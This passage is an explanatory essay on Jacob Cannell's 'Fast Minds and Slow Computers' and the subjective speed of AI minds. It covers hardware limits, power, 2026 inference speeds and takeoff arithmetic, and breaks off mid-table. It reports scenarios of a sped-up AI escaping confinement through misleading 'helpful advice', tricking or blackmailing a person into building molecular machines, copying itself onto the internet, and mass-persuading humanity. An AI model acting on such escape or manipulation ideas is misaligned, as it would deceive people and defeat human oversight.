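# Jacob Cannell's "Fast Minds and Slow Computers" and the subjective speed of AI minds

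## The argument of the 2011 post

Jacob Cannell, a programmer with a long-standing interest in AI modelled on the brain, posted the essay "Fast Minds and Slow Computers" in 2011 on LessWrong, a community website about rationality and AI. He asks the reader to imagine an artificial brain that thinks a million times faster than a human one, while ordinary computers still run at their usual speed. He concludes that such a mind would have little use for programming or for copying itself, and that it would gain influence mainly by writing to people.

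The argument depends on subjective time, which is time measured by how much thinking a mind gets done rather than by an outside clock. The speed-up factor is the number of units of subjective time that pass for a mind in one unit of clock time. It is 1 for a human and 1,000,000 for Cannell's imagined mind. The factor describes serial speed, which is how fast one mind completes steps that must follow one another. Throughput, by contrast, is the total work that all copies of a mind, running side by side, complete per unit of clock time. A million human-speed minds have the same throughput as Cannell's single fast one, but none of them can finish in half a minute a chain of reasoning that takes a human a year.

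The post is relevant to a wider debate about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. A fast takeoff takes days or months. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for it in 1965: a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". The mind Cannell describes is an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the range of intellectual work that humans do), which makes it a possible candidate for starting such an explosion. To redesign itself, however, it would have to wait for ordinary computers to compile, simulate and test, and if Cannell is right, that wait would be very long.

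### Earlier versions of the idea

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described a mind running a million times faster than a human's before Cannell did. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used the idea to attack a proposal by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine a superhuman machine and still use its results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times slower than they do. Over some years of their own time, he argued, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. He called such a sped-up mind "weak superhumanity" and did not expect it to last more than a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would amount to more than 57,000 subjective years. He also regarded speed as the lesser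 kind of superintelligence, and doubted that running a dog's mind very fast for a thousand dog years would produce any human insight.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-safety researcher who founded LessWrong, supported the idea on physical grounds, pointing out that the brain operates far from physical limits. Its fastest fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second. Each operation of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, dissipates about 15,000 attojoules, while the thermodynamic minimum for ordinary computing at room temperature is about 0.003 attojoules per bit. Yudkowsky inferred that a brain could physically run a million times faster without being shrunk, cooled or made to use quantum computing. Such a brain would experience a subjective year in 31 seconds.

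He also addressed the objection that a fast mind can change the world only as fast as its machinery moves. He imagined all of humanity in a box, able to touch the outside only through sluggish alien tentacles or robot arms that moved at a few microns per second. People would use their ingenuity to find the shortest path to faster arms. In Yudkowsky's sketch of such a path, the mind works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise to order, and then pays, blackmails or tricks one person into mixing the vials that arrive. The resulting proteins form a crude molecular machine, which starts a series with each machine building a better one. He guessed that this would take about a week of clock time once the mind had solved protein folding, which the mind would experience as some 19,000 years.

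Cannell starts from the same premise about subjective speed as Yudkowsky but reaches a different conclusion about protein folding. Yudkowsky makes it the AI's first step, whereas Cannell lists it among the computations that would be impractical for a fast mind with slow computers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* later made "speed superintelligence" the usual name for such a mind. In a passage from the book, reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a mind running at 10,000 times human speed spends hours watching a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet. At a million times human speed, it completes a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

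### The artificial cortex

Cannell bases his case for the speed on a contrast between the brain's slow material and its fast layout. He gives the example of a new sentence, "What a cantankerous bucket of defective lizard scabs." To understand it, the brain must match each part against a memory that Cannell puts at about 10^14 bits, and it does so in around a second. A single concept takes only a few dozen ticks of the slow neural clock. A conventional computer keeps memory and processing separate (the Von Neumann design), so it has to fetch data before comparing it. In a few dozen of its own, much quicker, ticks, it could barely search the small cache on the processor chip, and one fetch from disk takes millions of ticks.

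The brain avoids fetching values from memory because a synapse both stores a value and computes with it. A digital multiplier may use hundreds of thousands of transistors to do the work of one synapse. Those transistors mostly provide precision, which is valuable in accounting but of little use in finding patterns in noisy data.

So Cannell's artificial cortex would copy the circuit layout of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, but build it from memristors. A memristor is an electronic component whose resistance depends on past current, so it too can store a value and compute with it in one place. Chips that combine memory and computation in this way are called neuromorphic hardware. Cannell thought neuroscientists were not far from fully understanding the circuit that repeats across the cortex. He did not see density as an obstacle either, because chip makers were already working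 at 32 nanometres, while the gap inside a synapse measures about 20 nanometres and the whole synapse several times more. He noted that Hewlett-Packard expected to have dense, affordable memristor devices on the market in 2013.

Cannell estimates the cost of the parts by counting about 10^14 synapses and assigning each a memristor. Because memristors would have to compete with flash memory, he prices them like flash, at roughly $2 per gigabyte in 2011 and half that within a few years. A brain of human size would need a couple of hundred terabytes, or about two bytes per synapse, which would cost $200,000 at $1 per gigabyte. This covers only the memory modules, and Cannell concedes that the wiring is harder. He estimates that about 100 gigabits per second flow between the regions of a human brain. A millionfold speedup would raise this to 100 petabits per second, for which he looks to the optical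 links that IBM and Intel were developing. He writes that the complete machine "may use a megawatt of power and cost millions".

The speed-up factor comes from the rate at which silicon switches, which is billions of times per second. In a companion post, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, Cannell says that a brain-like design in such circuits could compute a thought in about a thousand clock cycles or fewer. At a billion cycles per second, that makes a million thoughts in the second or so that a person needs for one. This result depends on the thousand-cycle estimate. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar calculation but allows a thousand transistor operations for each nerve spike, rather than a thousand cycles for a whole thought. It gets a factor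 of 10,000, which it offers as an illustration rather than a forecast.

The hardware still has to develop a mind, and Cannell holds that a mind is only as good as the environment it comes to reflect. In his scenario, the designers therefore raise a small population of these brains in a virtual world that recreates a typical human childhood. They watch from outside, play many of the characters themselves, and conceal the simulation until they judge the minds ready. Because people play some of the characters, the childhood presumably has to run at close to human speed, and the million-fold rate comes later.

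Cannell uses this upbringing to justify asking the reader to imagine being the machine, which writers on AI risk generally forbid. Yudkowsky (2006) opens the draft chapter he circulated with a long warning against anthropomorphism, and remarks that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Cannell makes an exception only for the artificial brain. Because it has a human circuit plan and a human childhood, he thinks it is fair to ask what you would do in its place. The rest of his argument therefore applies only to brain-like AGI and to any other designs that share the relevant features.

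### The world at a millionth of its speed

The conversions need one rule. For a mind with speed-up factor *s*, an outside interval of length *t* lasts *s* × *t*, and an outside process with rate *r* appears to run at *r* / *s*. With *s* at one million:

| On the outside clock | For the mind |
|---|---|
| 31.6 seconds | 1 year |
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| A computer running at 1 GHz | A computer running at 1 kHz |
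| A program that compiles in 30 seconds | A program that compiles in about a year |
| A network link of 1 gigabyte per second | A link of 1 kilobyte per second |
| Light at 300,000 kilometres per second | Light at 300 metres per second |
| About a million books per calendar year | One book per year |

Cannell rounds the first figure to 30 seconds, which is harmless. In a comment under the post, however, he gives the subjective speed of light as 300 centimetres per second, which is too slow by a factor of a hundred. The correct figure is 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound in air. Even at that speed, a signal to the far side of the Earth would take more than 18 subjective hours.

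In the story, a mysterious character stops time, reveals to the mind that its world is a simulation, and shows it how to run at full speed. The mind first finds that its computers have slowed down along with everything else. Graphics chips would have to draw 60 million frames per second to keep a picture moving smoothly, which they cannot do, so the mind sits in a dark room with a text terminal. From its perspective, the computer behind the terminal runs at kilohertz speeds. Compiling even a simple C++ program takes a subjective year, and processor design and protein folding are hopeless.

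Escape onto the internet looks no better. The mind would need thousands of graphics chips to run a single copy of itself outside its own hardware, and the network connecting them probably lacks the bandwidth. Cannell estimates that even a minimal cycle of compiling, debugging and deploying the software would take hundreds of subjective years. The resulting copy would think at ordinary human speed, adding about a millionth to the mind's existing throughput. This is the argument at its strongest, since it does not depend on the mind being impatient. But three hundred subjective years are less than three hours of outside time, so the work looks prohibitive only if the mind measures it in subjective time, as Cannell assumes a human-like mind would.

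### Seven billion readers

Text remains practical despite the slowdown. A kilobyte per second is roughly the speed of a dial-up modem in the early 1990s, and at that rate a half-megabyte plain-text book arrives in a little over eight minutes, far faster than anyone could read it. Writing requires even less of the equipment, and Cannell says the terminal that was useless for engineering "will make for a handy typewriter".

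The mind therefore studies, and it has time to master cognitive science, evolutionary psychology, linguistics, the history of religions, marketing and much else. Then it writes one book per subjective year. People outside receive a new book every half minute, or about 2,700 a day, and Cannell expects the mind to eventually rival the publishing output of the whole world.

He gives more weight to what the books would do, writing that "There are seven billion human brains on the planet, and they are all hackable." Influencing those brains is more attractive than the failed plan of self-copying, which would take centuries of subjective labour to yield one extra mind at human speed when billions already exist. Cannell's precedent is evidently the founding of Islam, though he does not name it. A man withdrew to a cave, the ideas that came to him there became a book, the book started a religion,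 and a tribe of nomads became a world power. Cannell observes that all of this came from a human being who thought at normal speed.

Cannell claims that for each individual there must be some shortest path to persuasion, a message fitted to that person's language and worldview, and that a mind with enough time could look for it. But he says that no universally compelling argument exists, and that no string of words can move a mind from any starting point to any other. A single mind running a million times faster than a human would at least have the time, since at one subjective hour per person it could write to all seven billion people in under ten months of clock time. Cannell adds that the message would itself be a messenger, which presumably means that the people it persuaded would spread it.

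### Where the argument can fail

The speed, the uselessness of slow computers and the turn to persuasion are separate claims, and refuting one does not settle the others. If a factor of a million is out of reach, slow tools would still hamper a slower mind, though less severely, since the 30-second compile would take three and a half subjective days at a factor of 10,000 and a little over eight hours at 1,000. Even if the speed is attainable, the dark room could be mistaken, for instance if the fast hardware that runs the mind could also run its programs.

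Of the three, persuasion has the weakest connection to the argument. A mind with excellent tools might still find it worthwhile, and a mind with no tools might be bad at it. The people being persuaded also live in the time shown in the left-hand column of the table. If a correspondent considers a letter for twelve hours, the mind waits nearly 1,400 years. Whether the letter works depends on how people change their minds, which can't be inferred from clock rates.

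## Could a mind run a million times faster?

In the comments under his 2011 post, Cannell predicted that the first artificial cortexes would run at anything from human speed to a few dozen times faster, far short of a million, and that engineers would raise the speed from there. When a reader asked why the post emphasized memristors, he agreed that they were not essential, since ordinary transistors and capacitors could do the same job. Memristors would add perhaps a factor of ten, but the millionfold speed depended more on wiring. He thought the best links available in 2011 would limit the speed-up to a factor of 100 to 1,000.

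He based this on a cortex of about 20 billion neurons, each firing about once a second, with 5 per cent of the connections running between distant regions. With efficient coding, the long-distance traffic comes to about a gigabyte per second. A thousandfold speed-up would raise it to a terabyte per second, which a few hundred computers on the fastest Ethernet links could carry. A millionfold speed-up would need a petabyte per second, about a twelfth of what the post itself had allowed.

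### The memory limit

Another reader asked why one could not build the cortex from a very large number of GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI today. Cannell answered that such a machine would be about a million times slower than a purpose-built cortex, and so would run at roughly human speed.

The reason is that a GPU keeps memory and processing separate, in two flat grids. Memory grows with the area of its grid, but data can leave only across the edge, so the amount that crosses in one clock cycle grows with the square root of the memory. Cannell estimated that the GPUs of the time could move about 100 bytes per cycle out of a billion bytes of memory. At that rate, a chip needs ten million cycles to go through its memory once. At a billion cycles per second, it can do this a hundred times per second, which is about how often a fast neuron fires. An artificial cortex could use its whole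 memory in every cycle.

One commenter thought Cannell was wrong to count bandwidth at all. The commenter argued that each connection in the brain has its own fibre, whereas processors exchange messages through shared switches, and that programmers know little about writing massively parallel software for such a network. Cannell replied that this was a problem of geometry that new computer science would not solve. Chips are flat, so the remedy is to stack them, which makes them harder to cool. The commenter insisted that IBM Research and others already had ways of laying out higher-dimensional networks on ordinary silicon, but could not point to a publication, so the claim is hard to assess.

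Another reader doubted that anyone knew which features of the brain to copy. The reader argued that engineers can ignore the molecules in a processor because people designed it in layers, but evolution only needed neurons to work, so any detail of a neuron might matter. Cannell was confident that the essentials were already known. He held that the cortex performs a kind of statistical inference, which takes very roughly one low-precision multiplication and addition per synapse per update. The language models of 2026 give his view some support, since they do a great deal of human intellectual work with units far simpler than neurons. But they are not copies of the cortex, and nobody has yet built the machine he described.

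### Power and heat

Eleven years after the post, Cannell returned to the physics in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a long essay where he argues that the brain comes very close to the limits of what matter can compute. Yudkowsky had put a synapse's energy use millions of times above the theoretical minimum. Cannell objects that a synapse does much more than flip a bit. He treats its operation as an analogue multiplication with about 8 bits of precision, which needs some 100,000 charge carriers to rise above the noise. At a tenth of an electronvolt each, they require about 1,600 attojoules in total. That is about a tenth of Yudkowsky's figure for a synapse, so the gap shrinks to a factor of about ten. The result is sensitive to the precision he assumes, because the energy grows exponentially with the number of bits, and direct estimates from the hippocampus put the average synapse closer to 5 bits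 than 8.

If the energy per operation can hardly fall, power has to rise in proportion to speed. Cannell takes 1 kHz, the top firing rate of neurons, as the brain's clock rate and 10 watts as its power, then estimates the power a neuromorphic device of the same size would need at higher rates. The last column below gives the temperature the device's surface would reach if it could lose heat only by radiation, calculated from his figures with the standard law of thermal radiation.

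| Clock rate | Speed-up factor | Power | Heat per square metre | Uncooled temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 1 | 10 W | 1 kW | about 360 K |
| 1 MHz | 1,000 | 10 kW | 1 MW | about 2,000 K |
| 1 GHz | 1,000,000 | 10 MW | 1 GW | about 11,500 K |

The temperature in the middle row is about what a working GPU would reach without its heatsink and fans, so a factor of 1,000 looks feasible. The temperature in the bottom row is about twice that of the sun's surface.

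Ten megawatts is only ten times the power Cannell mentioned in 2011. At that power, a subjective year of thought uses about 88 kilowatt-hours, or $4.40 worth of electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. The difficulty is getting the heat out of something the size of a brain. Engineers could spread the circuits over ten square metres, which would reduce the heat per unit area to that of a GPU, but signals would then have to travel further. Cannell estimates that a signal covers about 10 centimetres per cycle at these speeds, so crossing a flat machine three metres wide would take about 30 cycles. Any thought that drew on distant regions would run perhaps 30,000 times faster than in a human, rather than a million.

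### A thousand copies at human speed

*Brain Efficiency* also applies the memory limit to the GPUs of 2021. One GPU has roughly enough arithmetic power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Holding the network therefore takes about 1,000 GPUs, which together have a thousand times the arithmetic power one mind needs.

That mind still runs at about human speed, because each step of its thinking requires reading all the connection strengths from memory, which takes about as long as a step in the brain. Once a connection strength reaches the processor, the processor can apply it to many copies of the mind in little extra time. The spare arithmetic therefore goes into running about 1,000 copies side by side, which raises total throughput a thousandfold but doesn't make any single copy think faster.

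This greatly weakens the picture of a lone mind in a frozen world. On such hardware, the first AGI would be many identical minds running at human speed. The post treats copying as a ruinous project, but this hardware would provide the copies at no extra cost. In the discussion under the essay, Cannell still made a case for fast minds. He argued that neuromorphic chips would eventually win on cost, and imagined one design running 1,000 different minds, with 1,000 copies of each, at 100 times human speed. But he thought that AGI on GPUs would probably come first.

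The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that energy is cheap. He wrote that nobody would care if an AI used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as John von Neumann's brain, provided it was smarter than von Neumann and thought a thousand times faster. He believed that energy made up less than a tenth of the cost of computing, and pointed out that the brain has to be slow because it runs on very little power, a limit computers don't share. Cannell answered that more power gives "Faster clock speed but not faster thought speed", because a GPU uses its extra cycles to simulate a large circuit with too little memory. He added that GPUs are excellent at simulating insect brains at high speed.

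Kokotajlo is right about the cost, as the $4.40 suggests, but his reply does not address the memory limit. Cannell overstated that limit when he told Kokotajlo that even a million GPUs would only yield more copies. If engineers divide a network among more chips, each chip has less to read at every step, so the steps get shorter until the delay in passing results between chips becomes the limit. Chip makers have since used this approach.

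### Clock speed and the speed of thought

The AI researcher Ege Erdil criticized the comparison between neurons and transistors more directly in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times per second, but nothing useful happens in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. With other delays added, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes 4.5 microseconds. One large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

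A language model writes one token (about three quarters of a word) at a time. For each token, the data pass through perhaps 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and every multiplication has to wait for the previous one. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 tokens per second. Erdil noted that this was not far from human reading speed, and concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people.

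His ceiling is partly economic, however, because each step needs 100 microseconds only if the operator wants to keep the chip fully occupied. At the 4.5-microsecond minimum, the same 200 steps would take under a millisecond, allowing about 1,100 tokens per second on a mostly idle A100.

An engineer who works on AI accelerators went much further in reply to Erdil, suggesting that hardware could give every connection in a network its own multiplier, as the brain gives every connection its own synapse. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an Nvidia H100 has, and the result would run about a million times faster than the brain. Erdil answered that a chip with enough multipliers for a whole brain would cover about two square kilometres, and that the speed of light would limit its clock to about 300 kHz. The engineer then proposed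 linking some 10,000 separate chips optically, but conceded that no one would build this soon, because the same silicon would earn more as slower hardware shared by many users.

The dispute resumed over Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Their speedup factor of 10,000 allows 1,000 transistor operations for each spike of a neuron that fires a hundred times per second. One critic called this an "egregious error". Others on LessWrong argued that 1,000 transistor operations are far too few to reproduce what a spike does, since it reaches about a thousand synapses. They added that a single multiplication takes thousands of transistors.

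A commenter, Max H, defended the book by reading the 1,000 operations as successive clock cycles, with any number of transistors working in each. The thousand synapses can all be computed at once, so they require a larger machine but not more time. A multiplication takes around eight cycles, well under the thousand available. One critic, who had called the passage "utterly false", withdrew the charge after reading this argument.

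Another commenter calculated that an H100 would need a million cycles to simulate one round of spikes among 7,000 fully connected neurons. That figure is for multiplying two 7,000 by 7,000 matrices. One round of spikes requires multiplying one such matrix by a list of 7,000 values, which is 1/7,000 of the work.

Max H seems right about what silicon permits, though Erdil was right about the machines people were using. Erdil's second argument is weaker. He estimated that silicon chips have about 10,000 times the brain's power density, and took this as independent support for the book's figure. Cannell, who measures heat per unit of surface, puts the ratio for GPUs closer to 1,000. Power density also translates into speed of thought only if a chip uses its power as efficiently as the brain does, and a GPU uses much of its power to move data.

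### How fast AI ran in late 2026

In about 2023, a reader asked Cannell how the hardware predictions in his 2011 post had held up. He replied that memristors, the component at the centre of the post, "were overhyped and crashed", though research on them continued. He counted the general shift to parallel chips as a success, citing Nvidia's rise as proof. He also estimated that GPUs could train transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, at perhaps 10,000 times human speed. During training, a model can process thousands of tokens at once because the whole text is already available, but when it writes, it has to produce them one at a time.

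Zewe (2022) describes a programmable resistor, built at MIT, that works about a million times faster than a synapse in the brain. Building a whole mind that runs that fast is much harder because of the wiring and heat problems described above.

The more practical advance has been to bring memory closer to computation in ordinary silicon. Cerebras, a Californian chip maker, builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps a model's connection strengths on the wafer. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model ran up to 14 times faster on this hardware than in Standard mode. According to VentureBeat (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured a similar speed for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that encode what a network has learned). Techzine's *Cerebras launches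 CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports Cerebras's own test of its newest machine, the CS-4, on a much smaller model.

GPUs have also sped up. In October OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that runs on Nvidia GPUs at up to eight times its standard rate. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, quotes an OpenAI executive saying the company used its internal models to optimise the software. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) describes a November test in which one session on an Nvidia rack ran 42 per cent faster than about a month earlier.

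Taalas, a Toronto startup, has gone furthest. It builds a single model permanently into a chip's transistors, so storage and computation happen in the same place, much as Cannell wanted. Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the first chip runs a small model from 2024 and that compressing the model reduced its quality somewhat. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) describes an outside trial that measured 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second on typical questions. When asked for a 100-page book, the chip produced a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds.

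To convert these rates into speed-up factors, the table uses a human rate of 10 tokens, or about seven and a half words, per second. People normally speak and type more slowly than that, so this choice makes the speed-up factors smaller.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Speed-up factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | 5 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 75 | OpenAI |
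| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on an Nvidia rack | 848 | 85 | EconoTimes |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 98 | VentureBeat |
| gpt-oss-120B on the Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | 440 | Techzine |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 17,000 | 1,700 | Bajic |

Tokens are a rough measure of thought. Much human thinking never becomes words, and a model may need ten times as many tokens as a person to solve one problem and a tenth as many for the next. Tokens from different models aren't equivalent either. As Erdil pointed out, a designer can make a model faster by giving it fewer layers, but its answers get worse. The table shows the same tradeoff, with the weakest model having the highest factor. Every factor would be about seven times larger if the comparison were with a person typing one word per second. For the strongest models, a reasonable estimate is somewhere between 10 and a few hundred.

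That range will probably rise. Cerebras (2026) projects over 1,000 tokens per second for models with more than 10 trillion parameters. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 on frontier models, compared with a realistic 100 for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. They also say Cerebras's hardware has 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a GPU. Removing most of the memory limit would therefore increase speed only about 40-fold, because other delays then limit it.

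Those delays make the larger speed-ups hard to reach. A speed-up of 10,000 would mean 100,000 tokens per second, or 10 microseconds per token. Cerebras gives 2 microseconds as the shortest delay between wafers, so a model could cross between wafers at most five times per token, and the largest models are spread over many wafers. A speed-up of a million would leave 100 nanoseconds per token. If each token still needed Erdil's 200 successive multiplications, each multiplication would have to finish in half a nanosecond, or half a cycle of a one-gigahertz clock.

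## What a fast mind could do with slow computers

Cannell's 2011 post asked readers to imagine being the machine, and the longest exchange in the comments was about whether a mind could bear to live at such a speed. One reader pointed out that a mind running a million times faster than a human's would wait a month for someone to finish a sentence. Few hermits have lasted ten years without human contact, and this mind would experience ten years in less than six minutes of real time. The reader compared this to solitary confinement, which many people consider torture, and expected to "go mad" under those conditions.

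He replied that some people would go mad, but not all. He said that writers and monks shut out the world for long periods, and that the mind would be no worse off than someone stuck in a basement with an old computer and an internet connection. The reader answered that even monks don't go for months without hearing anyone speak.

Cannell's better reply was that the mind could change its clock rate at will. At human speed, it could live in a detailed virtual world and talk to ordinary people. At 1,000 times human speed, the graphics would drop to the level of a simple video game, and its only company would be other AIs running at that rate. At a million times human speed, it would have a text terminal and the company of any minds as fast as itself. He added that anyone who could build one such brain could build two or three, so the mind would not have to be alone.

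The reader replied that minds with companions like these would be unlikely to care much about humans, who would be too slow to talk to. This seems a more serious problem than boredom. Cannell's designers rely on a human childhood to produce a human-like mind, but in one day at full speed, a group of such minds would have about 2,700 years to grow apart from the people who raised them.

The variable clock rate also weakens Cannell's case against programming, which counts a 30-second compile as a year of the mind's life. A mind that can slow down can start the compiler, pause, and resume when the program is ready. Another commenter suggested doing the same in conversation, with the mind adding a few "sleep" instructions to its own code after speaking and removing them when the answer came. The compile still takes 30 seconds of outside time, as it does for a human programmer, so a fast mind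 is never worse at engineering than a person with the same tools. By pausing, it loses only the thinking it could have done in the meantime, and if it has something else to work on, it can do that instead.

### Distance and patience

Cannell's companion post, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, applies the same slowdown to whole societies. He compares a message's travel time with the time one step of thought takes, about a millisecond for a neuron.

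| Society | Message delay, in steps of thought |
|---|---|
| Early humans sending messengers across a continent | over 10^9 |
| People using the internet | about 10^2 |
| Minds a million times faster than humans | about 10^8 |
| Minds a billion times faster than humans | about 10^11 |

When communication delays are long, each group comes up with new ideas and words faster than it can share them, so cultures and languages split. Minds a million times faster than humans would be about as cut off from each other as people were before the telegraph. A commenter gave the present-day example of electronic markets, where prices change too quickly for trading machines more than a few kilometres apart to exchange useful information.

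Cannell argues that fast civilisations would turn inward, because a voyage to another star would take an enormous amount of subjective time. Several readers rejected this argument. One asked why a machine that does a century's thinking in a day should care as little about tomorrow as people care about the next century. This reader thought the machine's patience would depend more on how long it expected to last and how far ahead it could predict. Others noted that a single patient civilisation would be enough to settle the stars.

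The case against engineering rests on the same assumption. If a mind valued everything 3 per cent less for each subjective year it had to wait, then at a million times human speed, a reward due tomorrow would be worth about 10^-36 of the same reward now. Such a mind would never compile a program, or write a letter and wait for someone to act on it. So impatience gives it no reason to prefer influencing people, Cannell's alternative, to engineering.

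### Working around the wait

Some readers thought slow computers would handicap a fast mind less than Cannell claimed, even if it stayed at full speed. One suggested using many workstations at once. Software teams lose much of their effort to coordination, and adding people to a late project makes it later (Brooks's law). A single fast mind could do a whole team's work, giving each separable part of the project one programmer's worth of effort, and lose almost no time except in switching tasks.

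The number of workstations a fast mind would need to stay busy depends on its speed-up factor. A human programmer might write for five minutes between 30-second compiles. At 100 times human speed, the writing takes three seconds, so the mind would need about ten machines. At a million times, it takes 0.3 milliseconds, and the mind would need about 100,000. Few projects divide into that many independent pieces, so most of the advantage would be wasted at the higher speed.

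Another commenter thought a fast mind could avoid delays caused by other people. If it relied on a library for the programming language Haskell, it would copy the library to its own data centre rather than wait years for volunteers to review its changes. It would spend a few subjective months or years rewriting, testing and documenting the library, and then email the maintainers that their version was obsolete. This would remove the human delay, but the compiling and testing would still run at the computer's ordinary speed.

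Readers also asked why the technology behind the artificial cortex could not produce faster computers. One thought it should allow massively parallel graphics chips, since drawing a picture divides easily into separate pieces. Cannell accepted that engineers could design special circuits for a richer virtual world at full speed, but said they would add a large cost. In the companion post he argues that ordinary computers will always seem slow to minds that run on the same kind of hardware, because faster circuits would speed up both. That holds for work that must be done step by step. For work that divides well, more hardware would shorten the wait, so a large enough budget could replace the dark room in Cannell's story with a richer world.

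### How much faster the work gets

Whether such a mind could set off a fast takeoff depends on how much of the work is thinking. Let *p* be the share of a task's time that goes into thinking, and *s* the speed-up factor. The rest of the time goes into waiting for machines, experiments or people, and takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, then gives the gain for the whole task:

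overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *s* at one million, a task in which thinking takes half the time gets done only twice as fast. If thinking takes 99 per cent of the time, the task gets done about 100 times as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking | Mind 10 times faster | Mind 100 times faster | Mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
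| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Raising the speedup from 100 to a million adds almost nothing to the gain in the first row and only doubles it in the last. Doubts about whether hardware can reach a million therefore matter less for takeoff than they seem to. The inconvenience also shrinks at lower speeds. At 100 times human speed, which is within the range of the fastest models of 2026, a 30-second compile feels like 50 minutes, which might annoy a programmer but would hardly make the work pointless.

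The essayist Gwern applies the same law in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, which considers a room from a Japanese cartoon. A year passes inside the room for each day outside. Google could send its Android programmers in and get a year's worth of patches the next day, but it would still have to test them in the real world and send them to customers. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for the room. The people inside grow old, can't send an email, and may lose months to a mistake that an outsider would have spotted.

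He then argues that an emulated brain running 365 times faster than a human would escape most of these drawbacks. It wouldn't age, and it could use the internet, though a page that loads in one second would seem to take over six minutes. When it had to wait, it could switch to another task or slow itself down. Gwern also applies Amdahl's law in the other direction, with the human as the bottleneck. As people's software tools get faster, the human share of the work eventually takes up nearly all of the time. Companies then have a strong reason to replace the human with an AI, even one only slightly better at using the tools.

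### Where the waiting comes from

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch recommended a way of explaining AI risk that leaves out the time a fast mind would spend waiting. He suggested showing people a slow-motion video of a crowd on a station platform and asking them to imagine AI making decisions and acting 10 million times faster than humans. He said people would be like plants to such a system. Critch had tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of whom saw the video, and thought that those who saw it spent considerably more time working out for themselves how things could go wrong. His impression was informal, and it concerns how persuasive the comparison is rather than how accurate.

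Commenters objected that actions would not speed up along with thoughts. One gave the example of a military drone that must wait for a human operator's permission to fire. An AI could remove that wait, but the drone would still fly at its usual speed. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a drone flying 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times as much energy. Another commenter replied that the human delays were the worrying ones, because whoever removed them would gain an advantage over rivals who kept people involved in the decisions.

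Some fields involve more unavoidable waiting than others. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, places astronomy and particle physics at one extreme, since doubling the speed of every astronomer's thoughts would only make them more frustrated about telescope time. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, because thinking is almost the only limit on progress. Results from 2026 fit this pattern. For example, Eisele (2026) mentions in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that a research version of Anthropic's Claude model found a proof that separates VP from VNP, two classes of algebraic problem. Mathematics also suits AI because computers can check the proofs.

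Yudkowsky thinks most fields are closer to mathematics than to astronomy, and his evidence is that most laboratories close overnight. If instruments were the bottleneck, nobody would leave them idle. This is a good argument for a small speed-up but not for a large one, because a laboratory open eight hours a day could at most triple the use of its equipment.

Beyond that point, his case rests on investment. People have had little reason to build faster instruments and robot arms, because slow human brains would have slowed the work anyway. Once thinking is fast, the money should go to whatever is still slow. The same may be true of software. In an online discussion of AI-written code, one programmer suggested that Haskell's compiler might be slow only because it had always been fast enough for its users. Yudkowsky concedes that new instruments take longer to build than new algorithms take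 to write, so a fast mind might still have to wait for them, though he doubts the wait would look long from outside. Even so, he did not expect faster hardware to be the main cause of an intelligence explosion, and put more weight on better algorithms.

### Fast researchers and scarce chips

AI research is the field that matters most for takeoff, and its experiments need expensive chips that a laboratory has every reason to keep in use. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) ask how much it would help to have faster researchers if the number of chips stayed the same. They imagine three companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of use of one Nvidia H100 chip.

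| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
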